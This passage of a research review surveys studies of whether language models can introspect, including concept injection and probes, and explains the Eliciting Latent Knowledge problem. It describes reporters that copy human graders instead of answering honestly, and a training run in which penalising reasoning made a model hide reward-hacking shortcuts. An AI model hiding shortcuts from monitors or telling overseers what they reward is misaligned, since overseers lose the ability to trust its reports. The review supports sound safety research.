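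Plunkett and colleagues (2025) trained models to choose between options by giving randomly generated weights to their features, so pretraining could not have linked this behaviour to a description. According to *Can LLMs Introspect?* (Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel, 2026), the models still reported the weights accurately. But a model could be recalling a stored description of how it tends to choose, as it would any other fact, rather than observing a choice as it happens. That would be good enough for someone who just wants to know what the model has learned to do.

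Binder and colleagues (2025) also found evidence of self-knowledge, in models they had trained to predict their own behaviour. A model was typically asked what the second character of its reply to some prompt would be. It predicted its own replies better than a second model that had been trained on the same facts about it. Song and colleagues object that the second model may have done worse because it was a different model, not because it lacked privileged access to the first. Singh and colleagues accept that the result may show privileged access, but point out that a model could succeed by running through the task and checking what it would say, as a person might if asked how they would reply to an invitation.

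### The reason a model gives for a choice

Models can be much less accurate about their reasons for a particular choice. Freedman and Toni (2026), in *Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making*, asked models to choose between two options, such as two drugs, each rated low, medium or high on four attributes. The model had to pick the drug that would best improve patients' outcomes over five years and name the attribute that mattered most. To find out what actually drove the choices, the researchers fitted a simple formula to 1,600 prompts for each model and subject:

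$$\log\frac{p}{1-p} = \beta_0 + \sum_f \beta_f d_f .$$

Here $p$ is the probability of choosing option A, $d_f$ is the number of levels by which A beats B on attribute $f$, and $\beta_f$ is the weight that attribute seems to have in the model's choices. For example, suppose $\beta_0$ is 0 and the weights are 1.2 for efficacy, 0.8 for safety, 0.5 for adherence and 0.3 for durability. Drug A is one level better on efficacy (+1.2) and two levels better on adherence (+1.0). Drug B is one level better on safety (−0.8) and two levels better on durability (−0.6). The total is 0.8, so the formula gives A a probability of 69%. Efficacy contributes most in A's favour, so it counts as the driver of the choice, and a model that chose A but named adherence would have given the wrong reason.

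On new problems, the formula predicted 80.4% of choices, averaged over three subjects and eight model settings. The models named the driver 61.0% of the time, ranging from 36.8% for GPT-5-nano choosing software without reasoning to 85.2% for GPT-5-mini choosing policies with reasoning. They weren't naming attributes at random, because when the researchers replaced durability with the thickness of the border on the drug's label, the models almost never named the border.

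The formula is only a reconstruction, and its errors make the models' reports look less accurate. When it predicts the wrong choice, the driver it identifies supports the option the model rejected, so a model that names a point in favour of the option it chose is counted as mistaken. If the models were counted as mistaken every time the formula predicted the wrong choice, they named the driver in about 76% of the choices it predicted correctly (61.0 divided by 80.4).

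Freedman and Toni also showed the two options to a fresh run of the same model and asked it to rate how decisive each attribute was, without asking it to choose. In 61.3% of cases, the attribute it rated most decisive was the one that had driven the original choice. So having just made the choice gave a model no visible advantage in explaining it. Since people judge explanations partly by how reasonable they sound, training on human feedback could widen the gap between the reasons a model gives and the causes of its choices.

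### Guessing the temperature

A model that correctly reports an internal setting may have inferred it from its own text. Comșa and Shanahan (2025), in *Does It Make Sense to Speak of Introspection in Large Language Models?*, asked Google's Gemini Pro 1.0 whether its sampling temperature was high or low. In one low-temperature case, it correctly answered that the setting was relatively low, citing its consistent and focused replies. They count this as a minimal example of introspection, since the temperature affected the text and the text affected the report. A related model wrote a poem about elephants and said that its creative process included reading the poem aloud several times. They don't count that report as introspection, since it most likely imitated what human poets say.

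The temperature example seems too weak to count as introspection. Song, Lederman and colleagues (2025), in *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI*, compare the example to taking a sleeping person's temperature and showing her the thermometer when she wakes up. She can correctly say that she has a fever, but anyone else in the room could have found out the same way.

One experiment tested how models judge their own temperature. Four GPT and Gemini models each wrote a factual, neutral or crazy sentence at temperatures from 0 to 2, then said whether their temperature was high or low. They nearly always said "high" after a crazy sentence and "low" after a factual one, whatever the real setting. Other models given the same sentences guessed the temperature just as well as the models that had written them, but neither did better than chance.

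Song and colleagues propose that introspection requires privileged access, meaning that a model introspects only if it can learn about its internal state more reliably than an outsider could with the same amount of computing or less. A model could be wrong fairly often and still meet this standard, as long as such an outsider would be wrong more often.

The temperature experiment couldn't have shown privileged access. Temperature affects the choice of token only after the last layer has finished, so no activation can carry information about it until a sampled token comes back as input. The experiment shows that a correct report can be an inference from visible text, but it provides little evidence about whether models can report states that their activations do encode.

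### Putting a concept into the activations

To test that, a researcher needs to know what is in the activations without relying on the model's word for it. Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, puts it there. First, a model processes the request "Tell me about dust", say, and Lindsey records its activations just before it replies ($h_{\text{dust}}$). Subtracting the average for other words ($\bar{h}$) leaves a pattern that stands for dust. Lindsey then adds this pattern, multiplied by a strength $\alpha$, to the activations $h$ while the model is answering a different prompt:

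$$h' = h + \alpha\,(h_{\text{dust}} - \bar{h}).$$

In the new prompt, the model is told that researchers may inject thoughts into it and is asked whether it detects one and, if so, what the thought is about. The text is the same whether or not a thought is injected, so the model can't find the answer by reading it.

Under three of Lindsey's four criteria, an introspective report must be accurate, depend on the state it describes, and be influenced by that state internally, not through text the model has already written. The second criterion excludes a model's correct statement that it is a transformer if it says so only because it was trained to. The third excludes a model's guess about its sampling temperature based on a sentence it wrote.

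The last criterion is that the model must represent the fact that it is in the state. Suppose researchers stimulate the activations for "love" and ask a model what it is thinking about. It may begin "I am thinking about", as almost any reply would, and then say "love" because that word has become the most probable. It can give this answer without recognising anything about itself. Asking whether there is an injected thought is a harder test, because making "love" more probable doesn't by itself lead the model to answer "yes".

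Claude Opus 4.1 succeeded in about 20% of trials at the best injection layer and strength. A trial counted as a success only if the model said it noticed something before mentioning the concept, and then named the concept correctly. None of the released Claude models reported an injected thought in 100 trials without an injection. The injections also didn't make Opus 4.1 more likely to answer "yes" to unrelated questions whose answer was "no", so a general push towards "yes" doesn't explain the result.

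In one failed trial, researchers injected the concept "ocean", and the model denied detecting anything and added that the ocean remained calm. If the injection was too strong, the concept dominated the reply or the text became garbled. Even in successful trials, researchers can check only whether the model detected the injection and named the right concept. Its vivid descriptions of how the thought felt may be invented. When researchers asked only whether anything unusual was happening, without explaining that they might inject thoughts, just 2 of 50 replies suggested introspection.

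In another experiment, Lindsey inserted an out-of-place word, such as "bread", into the model's own reply and then asked the model whether it had meant to say that. The model usually said the word was an accident. If Lindsey had also injected the pattern for "bread" into the activations before that point, the model accepted the word as intended and tried to justify it. It apparently judged whether the word was its own partly by checking earlier activations. This is closer to what a model might do in ordinary use, because it wasn't asked to look for injections.

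### Noticing a thought or noticing something odd

Singh and colleagues argue that these reports could come from a much simpler process, in which the model detects only that its state is unusual. Every injected trial in Lindsey's test was also unusual, so such a model would give the same yes-or-no answers as one that could tell when someone had changed its activations. To separate these explanations, they added trials in which the prompt, rather than an injection, pushed the model towards a concept. Four open models often mistook these trials for injections, despite instructions to distinguish the two.

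They couldn't test the Claude models in this way, because people outside Anthropic can't change those models' activations. But some of Lindsey's results suggest the same conclusion. Random patterns injected at a much higher strength made Opus 4.1 report an injection in 9 of 100 trials, and the words it then named showed no obvious pattern. Other researchers have since found that models detect a change far more reliably than they identify it. Some of the wrong guesses are common, concrete words such as "apple".

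Detecting that something is odd doesn't explain the trials in which Opus 4.1 named the right concept. Those trials are harder to dismiss, though the injected pattern might just make the concept's name more probable once the model has said that it noticed something. Noticing and naming may have separate causes, and neither cause would have to be a representation of the model's own state.

Singh and colleagues think that even perfect accuracy wouldn't settle whether a model monitors its own state. A program that prints "my activations were altered" whenever the activations are unusually large could detect changes very well. It would have privileged access, because an outsider who saw only the text couldn't do the same, but it wouldn't monitor its state in any richer sense. Showing that a model does more would require evidence of a separate internal process that represents the state.

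### Conflicting results in open models

Several studies in 2026 tested whether open models can report changes to their activations, with results that look incompatible:

| Models | What the model had to report | Result | Chance level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eight open models, 0.5 to 15 billion weights | Whether anything had changed | AUROC of about 0.5007 | 0.5 |
| Qwen, Llama and Gemma, 4 to 12 billion weights | Which of ten positions had changed, or none | 44% to 66% of changes located | 10% |
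| Olmo 3, 32 billion weights | Which of nine sentences had changed | 37.7% or 89.6%, depending on the layer | 11.1% |

The first row comes from *Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (Ferrara, 2026). Ferrara interrupted models while they worked on standard test questions, changed one part of the computation, and asked them whether anything had changed. Matching trials had no change, so a model would gain nothing by always claiming to notice one. Across more than 78,000 measurements, no model did better than chance. The AUROC (the same measure as AUC) was close enough to 0.5 to rule out an advantage of even 0.15 percentage points.

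In the two models where Ferrara had calibrated the strength of the changes, linear probes detected the changes with 75% and 95.8% accuracy, so the information was there to report. Ferrara also trained a model to report such changes. It correctly identified all 100 trials with a change and all 100 without one, although the particular changes were new to it, so the test could evidently detect the ability when a model had it.

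Qwen2.5-7B gave the same answer to the question in every trial that could be scored, but it was less confident in that answer when there had been a change. Its confidence alone distinguished trials with a change from those without one with an AUROC of 0.647, and a test that scores only the chosen word would miss this information. The result resembles that of the small Qwen model in Villuri and colleagues' study, which answered yes every time.

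The positive results in the second row come from *A Mechanistic Study of Language Model Introspection* (Zou, Sun and colleagues, 2026). The prompt listed ten words, and the researchers either added a concept to the activations at one of them or changed nothing. They scored only the first token of the answer, so it couldn't depend on earlier text in the model's reply. Qwen and Gemma correctly reported no change in almost 90% of the unchanged trials, but Llama did so in only 63%. With one set of shuffled labels, Llama wrongly reported a change in most of the unchanged trials.

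The models in these two studies are of similar sizes, so scale can't explain the difference. But the models were given different tasks under different conditions. Zou and colleagues first searched for the layer and strength at which each model did best, and kept the 300 concepts that it located most accurately. They also told the model in the prompt exactly where to look. When the changes were random but of the same size, the models found the position less often than chance. Some small models seem able to locate a well-chosen change among listed options but unable to recognise an arbitrary change in the middle of other work. Ferrara's conclusion that current open models can't introspect is too broad if it includes the first ability, though Ferrara limits it to the kinds of change tested.

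The Olmo results show how much the choice of layer matters. In *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection*, Rubin, Timmel and colleagues (2026) changed the activations for one of nine numbered sentences and asked the model which one they had changed. The finished pretrained model was right 89.6% of the time when they made the change in the first layer, but only 37.7% of the time when they made it six layers later. Testing only the later layer would have made the ability look rather weak.

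### Having the information and saying it

Because the Allen Institute published versions of Olmo 3 from throughout its training, Rubin and colleagues could also see when the model learned to report the change. Before any training, when the network's weights were random, a linear probe already identified the altered sentence 37.2% of the time. After only 8.4 billion tokens, the probe was 98.3% accurate, while the model's answers were still at chance. By the end of pretraining, the probe was 99.1% accurate and the model's answers were nearly as accurate.

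A probe can read the trace of a large disturbance even in an untrained network, which knows nothing about itself, because the network's design carries the disturbance forward to later tokens. A readable trace therefore isn't self-knowledge. Through training, the model learns to turn the trace into an answer. This is a real achievement, but a less impressive one because the disturbance is so easy to find. Reporting why it gave a particular answer might depend on much subtler traces.

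Zou and colleagues found some of the attention heads that turn a trace into an answer. A group of 32 heads in the middle layers, which they call gate heads, affects whether the model reports a change at all. One or two heads in a later layer, which they call router heads, affect which position it names. To test whether the two groups have these separate roles, they combined the gate heads' outputs from a run with a change at one position with the router heads' outputs from a run with a change at another. The model usually named the position from the router heads' run. When they instead reset the gate heads to their state in a run with no change, the model tended to answer "none", even if the router heads still supplied a position.

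A model can therefore have the location available and still deny that anything happened. The mechanism closely resembles the one that makes Claude 3.5 Haiku decline to answer questions about unfamiliar people. It may also explain Ferrara's results, although nobody has looked for gate heads in those experiments.

The same distinction may reconcile two findings about training. The pretrained models Lindsey tested often claimed to detect thoughts when there were none, and overall did no better than chance. Macar, Yang and colleagues similarly found in *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* that detection was strongest when a model was playing the assistant role it learned after pretraining, and concluded that this later training brings out the ability. Yet the Olmo model in Rubin and colleagues' main experiment had no assistant training. It had to pick one of nine sentences and couldn't answer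 that nothing had changed, so it couldn't raise a false alarm. Pretraining may be enough for a model to locate a change, and assistant training may teach it when to say that there is one.

Developers can also train models to make these reports. In *Training Introspective Behavior* (2025), a 7-billion-weight DeepSeek model correctly reported an injected thought about a volcano, a concept it had never been trained to report. Singh and colleagues exclude models trained this way from their tests because training may add a special-purpose detector instead of revealing a general ability. Such a detector would be useful for monitoring a known kind of tampering, but it would give people little basis for judging whether to believe the model on other subjects.

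### Reports that the input alone can explain

Some experiments study states that arise naturally, with no injection. Ji-An and colleagues (2025) sorted sentences into two groups according to a model's activations, showed the model some labelled examples and asked it to label new sentences. The model's success seemed to show that it could read its own activations, but Singh and colleagues found that a simple classifier did as well or better using only the model's representations of the words before any layer had processed them. When they shuffled the original labels, so that the groups no longer followed the sentences' meaning, the model's accuracy dropped almost to what it would get by always choosing the more common label.

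The same problem affects experiments on whether models can control their activations. Lindsey told models to think about aquariums while copying out an unrelated sentence, and their activations represented aquariums more strongly than when he told them not to, but the prompt named the thing to think about. Aoki, Takatsuki and colleagues (2026), in *In-Context Neurofeedback*, had models repeat one fixed sentence for 50 turns and after each turn gave them a score from a probe on their activations. The models had to raise the score without being told what it measured. Four open models showed small effects in some settings and no reliable control overall. This task is harder than following an instruction, so the result doesn't contradict Lindsey's. But it suggests that Lindsey's models had learned to respond to the word "aquariums" rather than to adjust their activations in general.

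The experiment closest to asking a model what it knows comes from Steinmetz Yalon and colleagues (2026). They gave models false statements, such as "The capital of France is Rome", and used the activations to measure how strongly the false answer competed with the learned one. They then divided the cases into three equally common groups by the strength of this conflict and asked the model to classify each case. Llama 3 70B was right 46% and 54% of the time on two versions of the task, where guessing would score 33%. A probe that Singh and colleagues gave only the initial representations of the two names, such as "France" and "Rome", scored 50% and 55%. Gemma 3 27B scored 48% and 42%, and the probe for that model scored 57% and 50%. The comparison is a little unfair to the models, which were given only 30 examples, while the probe could learn from a larger set. Still, some pairs of names evidently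 make a conflict more likely, and a model could learn that from the examples without monitoring its own activations.

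## The problem of making a model report what it knows

In the injection experiments, researchers changed the activations, so they could compare a model's report with the change they had made. No one can make that comparison when a model knows something about the world that people don't. In *Eliciting latent knowledge*, Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) asked how to train a model to answer questions honestly in that situation. They were at the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit that studies how to make advanced AI safe, and they named the problem ELK after their title. "Latent" means hidden from the people who are asking.

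### A diamond behind a camera

In the example, an AI system operates a building that protects a diamond, because the building has too many sensors and moving parts for people to operate. The system is built around a predictor, a network that takes in camera footage and a proposed sequence of actions and predicts what the camera will show next. The system tests many sequences with the predictor and carries out the one whose predicted footage people would rate highest.

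People rate only the footage, so a plan that lets a thief take the diamond and then shows the camera a picture of it will look as good as one that stops the thief. Extra cameras would help for a while, but a powerful enough search might find ways to fool those too.

But the predictor must have taken the tampering into account, or it couldn't have predicted that an empty vault would look full. Christiano and colleagues therefore add a reporter, a second output that reads the predictor's internal computation and answers questions such as "Is the diamond still on the pedestal?" The obvious way to train the reporter is on scenes so simple that people are sure of the answers, hoping it will also answer truthfully about scenes they can't follow.

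### Two reporters with perfect scores

To see what this training might produce, "Eliciting Latent Knowledge" supposes that the predictor and the people each reason with a Bayes net, a diagram of variables with arrows showing which depend on which. The people's diagram has a variable for the diamond's location, with values such as "in the vault" and "in a thief's bag". The predictor's diagram might instead have a variable for every point in space, recording what is there.

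One possible reporter, the direct translator, searches the predictor's points until it finds the diamond, then gives whichever of the people's options matches that location. Another, the human simulator, uses only the actions and the predicted footage. It works out what a person who saw them would conclude and gives that as its answer.

Suppose, for illustration, that the developers train the reporter on 1,000 questions whose answers they can check, all about whether the diamond is still there.

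| Scene | Training questions | Truth | Direct translator | Human simulator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing happens | 900 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| A thief takes the diamond in full view | 60 | No | No | No |
| A thief visibly tapes a photograph over the lens | 40 | No | No | No |
| A thief replaces the camera's signal without a trace | 0 | No | No | **Yes** |

Both reporters get all 1,000 questions right, and they would also score the same on 10,000 more of the same kinds. They differ only in the last row, the case the developers built the reporter for. The developers can't add that case to the training set because they would label it "yes" themselves.

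Mistakes in the labels make the problem worse. If five of the taped photographs fool the people who label the scenes, the human simulator still scores 100% while the direct translator drops to 99.5%, so training would favour the human simulator.

Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, proved general versions of both points. They call an answer truthful if it is correct, and honest if it is the one that the agent itself considers most probable. An answer $y$ to a question about $Y$ is honest if, given what the agent observes ($o$),

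$$P_{\text{agent}}(Y=y \mid o) \;\ge\; P_{\text{agent}}(Y=\hat{y} \mid o) \quad \text{for every alternative } \hat{y}.$$

For example, an agent that sees only temperature, rainfall and wind might put the chance of sunshine at 70%. "Sunny" is then its honest answer, even if the sky is overcast.

Their first theorem covers graders whose mistakes an agent can learn to predict. Every agent that performs as well as possible under all conditions will then copy the grader instead of being honest. The second theorem covers graders who make no mistakes in training but would make some elsewhere. A training method that has no preference among fully capable agents may then produce one that copies the grader.

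The paper's title is stronger than this result. The second theorem states only that such a method may fail, and it doesn't apply to methods that favour some agents because of how those agents work internally. Christiano and colleagues had already reached a similar view informally, and spent much of their effort on methods of that kind.

### Better labels and penalties

"Eliciting Latent Knowledge" evaluates training methods through a game. A "builder" proposes a method, and a "breaker" describes a possible world in which it would produce the wrong reporter. One plausible failure rules out a method, because the goal is to find one that will keep working however capable models become.

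One of the builder's ideas is to have a person operate the vault, tamper with it on purpose and then label the result. Someone who has just exploited one of a hundred flaws in the camera's software knows what happened, while a spectator may check for only three others and find nothing wrong. These labels would catch a reporter that copies the spectator, but not one that simulates a more thorough person who checks for all hundred flaws. The second reporter would still miss tampering based on physics that nobody understands.

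AI assistants could teach people more physics, but perhaps not enough. Training a network to predict how proteins fold may take far less computing than training one that can also explain why they fold that way.

Since better labels may not separate the two reporters, the builder turns to penalties. Training then minimises

$$\text{errors} + \lambda \times \text{cost},$$

where $\lambda$ sets the size of the penalty. Both reporters make no errors on the training questions, so the one with the lower cost wins.

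Training could penalise a reporter for complexity, measured by how many numbers it takes to describe the reporter. The human simulator has to contain a model of how people reason, while the direct translator needs only a dictionary from the predictor's variables to ours. If the model of a person takes a million numbers and the dictionary takes 200,000, the penalty favours the direct translator. But the dictionary gets longer as the predictor's variables get further from ours. For a predictor that works with atoms, the dictionary would have to get from atoms to molecules, then to solid objects and finally to diamonds, which might take five million numbers. The model of a person would still take one million, so the penalty would now favour the human simulator. The penalty would therefore fail for the most capable predictors, which are the ones people most need it for.

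A penalty on computing time looks more promising. The human simulator has to reason from the footage to an answer for every question, while the direct translator can reuse work that the predictor has already done. But if the predictor has 10<sup>13</sup> variables, even a brief check of many of them takes a lot of computation. The penalty would favour the direct translator only if the training questions required very hard reasoning from the human simulator, and it is difficult to find such questions that aren't also too hard for the predictor. An encrypted message, for instance, would be too hard for both. Christiano and colleagues couldn't rule out that a clever choice of questions would make this approach work.

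They also considered penalizing a reporter for using results that the predictor computes late. The predictor computes the footage last, so a reporter that depends on it should get the largest penalty. The breaker replies with a case in which a thief first rigs the camera to show a diamond forever, and only later decides whether to steal the real one. Once the camera is rigged, people will believe the diamond is safe whatever the thief decides. A dishonest reporter can therefore answer at that point, while an honest one has to wait for the theft.

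In *Prizes for ELK proposals*, the Alignment Research Center offered outsiders $5,000 to $50,000 for a method that would force the breaker to find a new counterexample. It received 197 proposals and paid out $274,000, according to its *ELK prize results*.

Several entrants suggested rewarding a reporter whose answers vary with the predictor's internal state, because the human simulator gives the same answer whenever the footage is the same. But a reporter could pass that test by using the internal state only as a source of random numbers to vary its answers.

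Another proposal was to penalise a reporter whose answers change abruptly when the situation changes only slightly. In one example, a thief raises a screen showing a film of the diamond, taking one second on the first attempt, half a second on the next, and so on. On the tenth attempt, the screen goes up between two frames of the video. The human simulator's answer then switches from "gone" to "safe", while the direct translator's answer is "gone" every time, so the penalty should favour the direct translator. The counterexample is a predictor that stores its view of the world as sentences. Inserting "not" barely changes a sentence but reverses its meaning, so an honest reporter's answers would also have to change abruptly.

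These arguments show that each method could fail, but they don't show that ordinary training would produce a human simulator. Christiano and colleagues think it plausible that a reporter trained only on easy questions would be honest, because the predictor already computes what is happening in the scene. Christiano put the chance that a solution for the worst case exists at perhaps 50%.

### When the predictor has no concept of a diamond

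The dictionary assumes that something in the predictor corresponds to our concept of a diamond. When such an assumption fails, Christiano and colleagues call it an ontology mismatch. An ontology is the set of things someone uses to describe the world.

This difficulty arose from another of the builder's ideas, which was to find the picture of the world that would let people predict the footage best, have people adopt it, and then ask them to label the scenes. The best picture for predicting pixels might not include diamonds or thieves, so people who adopted it could predict every frame and still be unable to say whether the diamond was there. We would be in a similar position if someone gave us the program that simulates our universe and we had to find ourselves in the code.

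A mismatch between the model's picture of the world and ours makes the dictionary longer, which is why the complexity penalty fails. It also leaves people with no obvious way to check an entry. If someone proposes that the diamond is present whenever variables 38 and 187 are equal, we can't tell from our own picture of the world whether that is right. Christiano and colleagues worry most about a jumble of computations that nobody would recognise as concepts, rather than a tidy mismatch like the one between atoms and objects.

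Some questions would still have clear answers even if a model described the world as constantly changing physical fields and had no concept of a lasting object. Suppose someone asks whether the chair in a room is the one that was there a minute ago. If nobody has touched it, the model should say yes. If someone has secretly swapped it for an identical chair, the model would be plainly wrong to say that the chair looks the same because nothing happened to it.

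Other questions don't have clear answers. Some people might believe that miasma, or bad air, causes flu. They might ask a model that represents viruses whether there was miasma at a party where ten guests fell ill. "Yes" seems reasonable if the guests caught flu from one another, and wrong if someone poisoned them. But the concept of miasma is too confused for there to be a definite answer in every case, so Christiano and colleagues wouldn't count a strange answer about it as a failure.

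Friedl and colleagues avoid the problem by assuming that the agent and its developers use the same variables. They acknowledge that ELK is hard even to define without this assumption, because it isn't clear what an honest answer would be about something the agent's model of the world doesn't include.

### Using the word "know" without a definition

Christiano and colleagues limit the problem of eliciting latent knowledge (ELK) to cases in which a model gives a clearly wrong answer and clearly knew better. They don't define knowledge, but an appendix lists the signs of it that they look for.

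The diamond case has all of these signs. The question is about a plain fact, and "yes" and "no" are very different answers. People understand how the diamond's presence affects what they see, and the model can predict how people use words such as "diamond". Some feature of the model's computation reliably correlates with the diamond's real location, and this correlation helps the model predict well, both in general and in this scene. These last signs combine correlation and use, the two ideas that Chalmers found in theories of representation.

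The list isn't a definition, because a case could show every sign and people could still doubt that the model knew. Christiano and colleagues don't expect a formal definition until someone has solved the problem, and until then they rely on people to judge whether a model knows something.

This is a sensible way to look for flaws, since a single clear case is enough to defeat a method. It is less useful for confirming that a method works. If a method passed every clear case, people could still disagree about what the model knew in the unclear ones, with no agreed way to settle the matter. Christiano and colleagues would be glad to get that far, but a developer who wants to measure how much of its knowledge a model does not report needs an answer for the unclear cases too.

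The online discussion of the prize touched on small models, where it is often unclear what the model knows. One reply invited "Paul/Mark" to correct it, so it presumably came from Cotra, the report's other author. It suggested that ELK only starts to apply to fairly smart models, which can talk about hypothetical situations, and called the case of linear regression with hand-picked inputs "kind of a philosophical question". A follow-up said that talking about what models know is "always extremely subtle", but that smarter models definitely know more, which makes clear failures easier to notice.

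Another reply took a firmer position. A linear regression, which is just a weighted sum of its inputs, has no latent knowledge, but even a purely linear network with three layers does. This is a surprising place to draw the line. Such a network computes

$$y = W_3 W_2 W_1 x,$$

and anyone can multiply the three grids of weights together to get a single grid $W$ with $y = Wx$. With one output, the network is equivalent to a linear regression and gives the same answer to every input. If only the network has latent knowledge, then having it must depend on the intermediate steps as well as on the answers, as it does for Budding's two networks that both place the Eiffel Tower in Paris.

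### An earlier attempt at a definition

About three years before the ELK report, Christiano tried to define more precisely when a system's answers leave nothing out. *Towards formalizing universality* compares a question-answering system, $A$, with another computation, $C$, such as a trained network. If $A$ is at least as well informed as $C$ on every subject, then people who listen to $A$ need not fear what $C$ knows.

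The beliefs of $A$ are its answers. $C$ may not answer questions, so Christiano allows every reasonable way of ascribing beliefs to it. An observer could assume that a chess program is trying to win, and infer from its moves how much it thinks a pawn is worth. Or if a program outputs 1 for the number 113,327 and would have output 0 if that number had not been prime, an observer could say that the program knows the number is prime.

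To compare the two sets of beliefs, Christiano uses the expectations of a third party, $E$. Write $E_A$ and $E_C$ for the estimates of $A$ and $C$. Then $A$ dominates $C$ if, for every bounded quantity $X$ and every suitably simple fact $\Phi$ about the two sets of beliefs,

$$E\big[X \mid \Phi(E_A, E_C)\big] = E\big[E_A[X] \mid \Phi(E_A, E_C)\big].$$

Suppose $A$ puts the chance that the diamond is gone at 80%, while the beliefs ascribed to $C$ put it at 10%. If $A$ dominates $C$, an observer who learns both figures should settle on 80%, because $C$'s figure adds nothing to $A$'s. Christiano calls a family of systems "ascription universal" if, for every $C$, it has a member that dominates $C$ under every reasonable way of ascribing beliefs. Ideally, that member would need only slightly more computing than $C$.

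The definition depends on the word "reasonable", which Christiano doesn't define formally. The main guidance is that the method of ascribing beliefs shouldn't do the hard computation itself, much as Aaronson required of anyone who interprets a waterfall as playing chess. Christiano wanted to compare what the two systems know, but wrote, "I have no idea how to define knowledge or justified belief."

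If the definition uses an observer instead, $A$ has to know everything the observer knows. As one reader pointed out, $A$ can't meet this condition if the observer thinks of a random number and keeps it secret. Christiano recognised that the definition depends on the observer and hoped that a better definition wouldn't.

Another reader objected that nobody can work out a system's beliefs from its outputs without first assuming how rational it is. Christiano replied to a similar question that there need not be one correct set of beliefs, because $A$ has to compete with all the reasonable ones. We then don't have to choose among them, but we still have to say which are reasonable. Christiano assumes for the sake of argument that if $C$ simulates, atom by atom, a room containing Alice and Bob, it has beliefs about them. $A$ then has to find the link between atoms and people, which is the problem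 of mismatched concepts again.

### A reading that makes every answer true

A critic trained in logic thought that even an honest translator could go wrong. Training rewards the reporter when its answers match those of its human teachers. The right dictionary between the predictor's representations and human words would produce matching answers, but so would any other dictionary that makes the teachers' answers true. The word "diamond" might then refer to the predictor's representation of eggs. Gödel's completeness theorem guarantees that every consistent set of first-order sentences has an interpretation that makes them all true.

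A predictor with only 20 internal variables, each either on or off, can form 2<sup>20</sup> = 1,048,576 patterns. A dictionary entry for "the diamond is present" has to mark each pattern as yes or no, and 1,000 labeled training scenes settle at most 1,000 of them. That leaves at least 1,047,576 patterns open, so at least 2<sup>1,047,576</sup> different entries agree with every label.

Penalising complexity would eliminate nearly all of these, since most have no short description. The critic replied that a short procedure could still generate a dictionary that matched whatever the teachers would say. It would pass as a translator while giving the same answers as a human simulator.

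The signs of knowledge in the ELK report do exclude such a dictionary. They require a feature that helps the predictor because it correlates with the diamond's real location, and an arbitrary pattern of variables wouldn't do that. But there is no training method that enforces this requirement. In later work, the Alignment Research Center tried to identify structure inside a model by searching for the reason behind correlations in the model's output. Its example was the Game of Life, a simulated grid of cells, in which it aimed to pick out gliders, small patterns that travel across the grid.

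The critic preferred to train the reporter on the work of researchers who study the internal workings of networks, and to track each of the predictor's concepts from its first appearance in training. This would encourage the reporter to follow the predictor's structure, but the reporter would also reproduce the researchers' mistakes, and the critic conceded that their methods still needed much improvement.

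The same critic argued that ELK should aim to elicit what the predictor believes, whether or not the belief is true. This matches the distinction Friedl and colleagues draw between honesty and truthfulness. Rewarding a reporter for discovering the truth by any means would turn ELK into the much larger task of automating science.

### Everything a Go program knows

In 2021, the AI safety researcher Daniel Filan challenged people to learn everything that the best program for playing the board game Go knows about it. The best one available to the public was KataGo. Someone who succeeded should be able to predict, without running the program, how it would respond to an opponent who copied its moves. They should also be able to write a new program that played the same way, without copying the original's numbers.

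Many readers doubted that this was possible, often because they disagreed about what a Go program knows. One suggested that much of its knowledge could be a weighted sum of 20,000 features of the board. If the weights follow no simpler pattern, people can only learn them as a list of numbers. Another pointed out that a game the program lost in training might leave only a 1% change to one connection, and thought it was a mistake to call this knowledge.

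One exchange concerned whether the rules of Go are known to a program that trains a Go network by having it play games and recording who wins. One participant proposed that to know something is to have a mental model that fits reality fairly well and from which the fact can be extracted fairly easily. By this standard, he or she said, the trained network knows a great deal about Go but the training program knows nothing, just as evolution doesn't know what dying is. The other participant replied that the training program contains a simulator of the game, and that extracting the rules from a simulator is easy. The first said the simulator was too simple to be a mental model, so they still disagreed, although they were using the same definition and could read all of the program's code.

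Filan listed several claims that might explain the scepticism and asked readers which ones they agreed with. Filan later added the claim that nobody should issue such a challenge without a good definition of what it means for a Go program to know things. Filan told another reader that part of the idea had been to find a satisfactory way to make the goal precise.

A more modest version, which survived the criticism better, would require a system that can answer any question about what the program knows, rather than fitting everything into one person's head. ELK also requires one answer at a time, so nobody has to memorise 20,000 weights. Answering such questions is straightforward for the tables that list the outcome of every chess position with only a few pieces left, because each entry translates into a sentence such as "White wins from here". But a Go network has no such entries, and someone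 would still have to decide which of its numbers count as an answer.

### Penalising a model for admitting shortcuts

Training can make a model's written reasoning a less reliable guide to what it knows, even though reading it seems easier than other ways of finding out. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) shows how this can happen, and *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes the report's main figures.

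In a small training run that wasn't part of any released model, a penalty for shortcuts (ways to get a high score without doing the task as intended) accidentally applied to the written reasoning too. Over the run, words associated with shortcuts became 61% less frequent in the reasoning, while signs of shortcuts in the solutions rose by 26%. The share of shortcuts that the model failed to mention rose from 11.2% at the start to 36.4% by the end.

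If the number of shortcuts also rose by 26%, there were 126 at the end for every 100 at the start. Unmentioned shortcuts would have gone from about 11 to 46, and mentioned ones from about 89 to 80. In a comparable run where the reasoning was no longer visible to the grader, mentions stayed roughly constant, which is good evidence that the penalty caused the change. Dragan and Popa (2026) give this result in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* as an example of why Google doesn't penalise what its models write in their reasoning.

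The case resembles the first theorem of Friedl and colleagues, in which an agent learns from a grader's mistakes to give the grader what it rewards. Here, the mistake was to mark down an honest admission. But ELK is hard even if the grader never makes a mistake, and this run doesn't test that case. The run also doesn't show that the model knew it was taking a shortcut and kept quiet, because training could have removed the words from its reasoning without leaving any internal state that represents the shortcut as a shortcut. Google could count the unmentioned shortcuts only because they left signs in the finished solutions, whereas the owners of the diamond have just the footage and the reporter's answers.

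## Tests on models whose knowledge is known in advance

In experiments, researchers can avoid the problem the diamond's owners face by putting the knowledge into a model themselves or by using facts they can check. They can then test whether a method finds what the model knows. Three judgements in AI safety call for such tests, and these judgements depend on different senses of "know".

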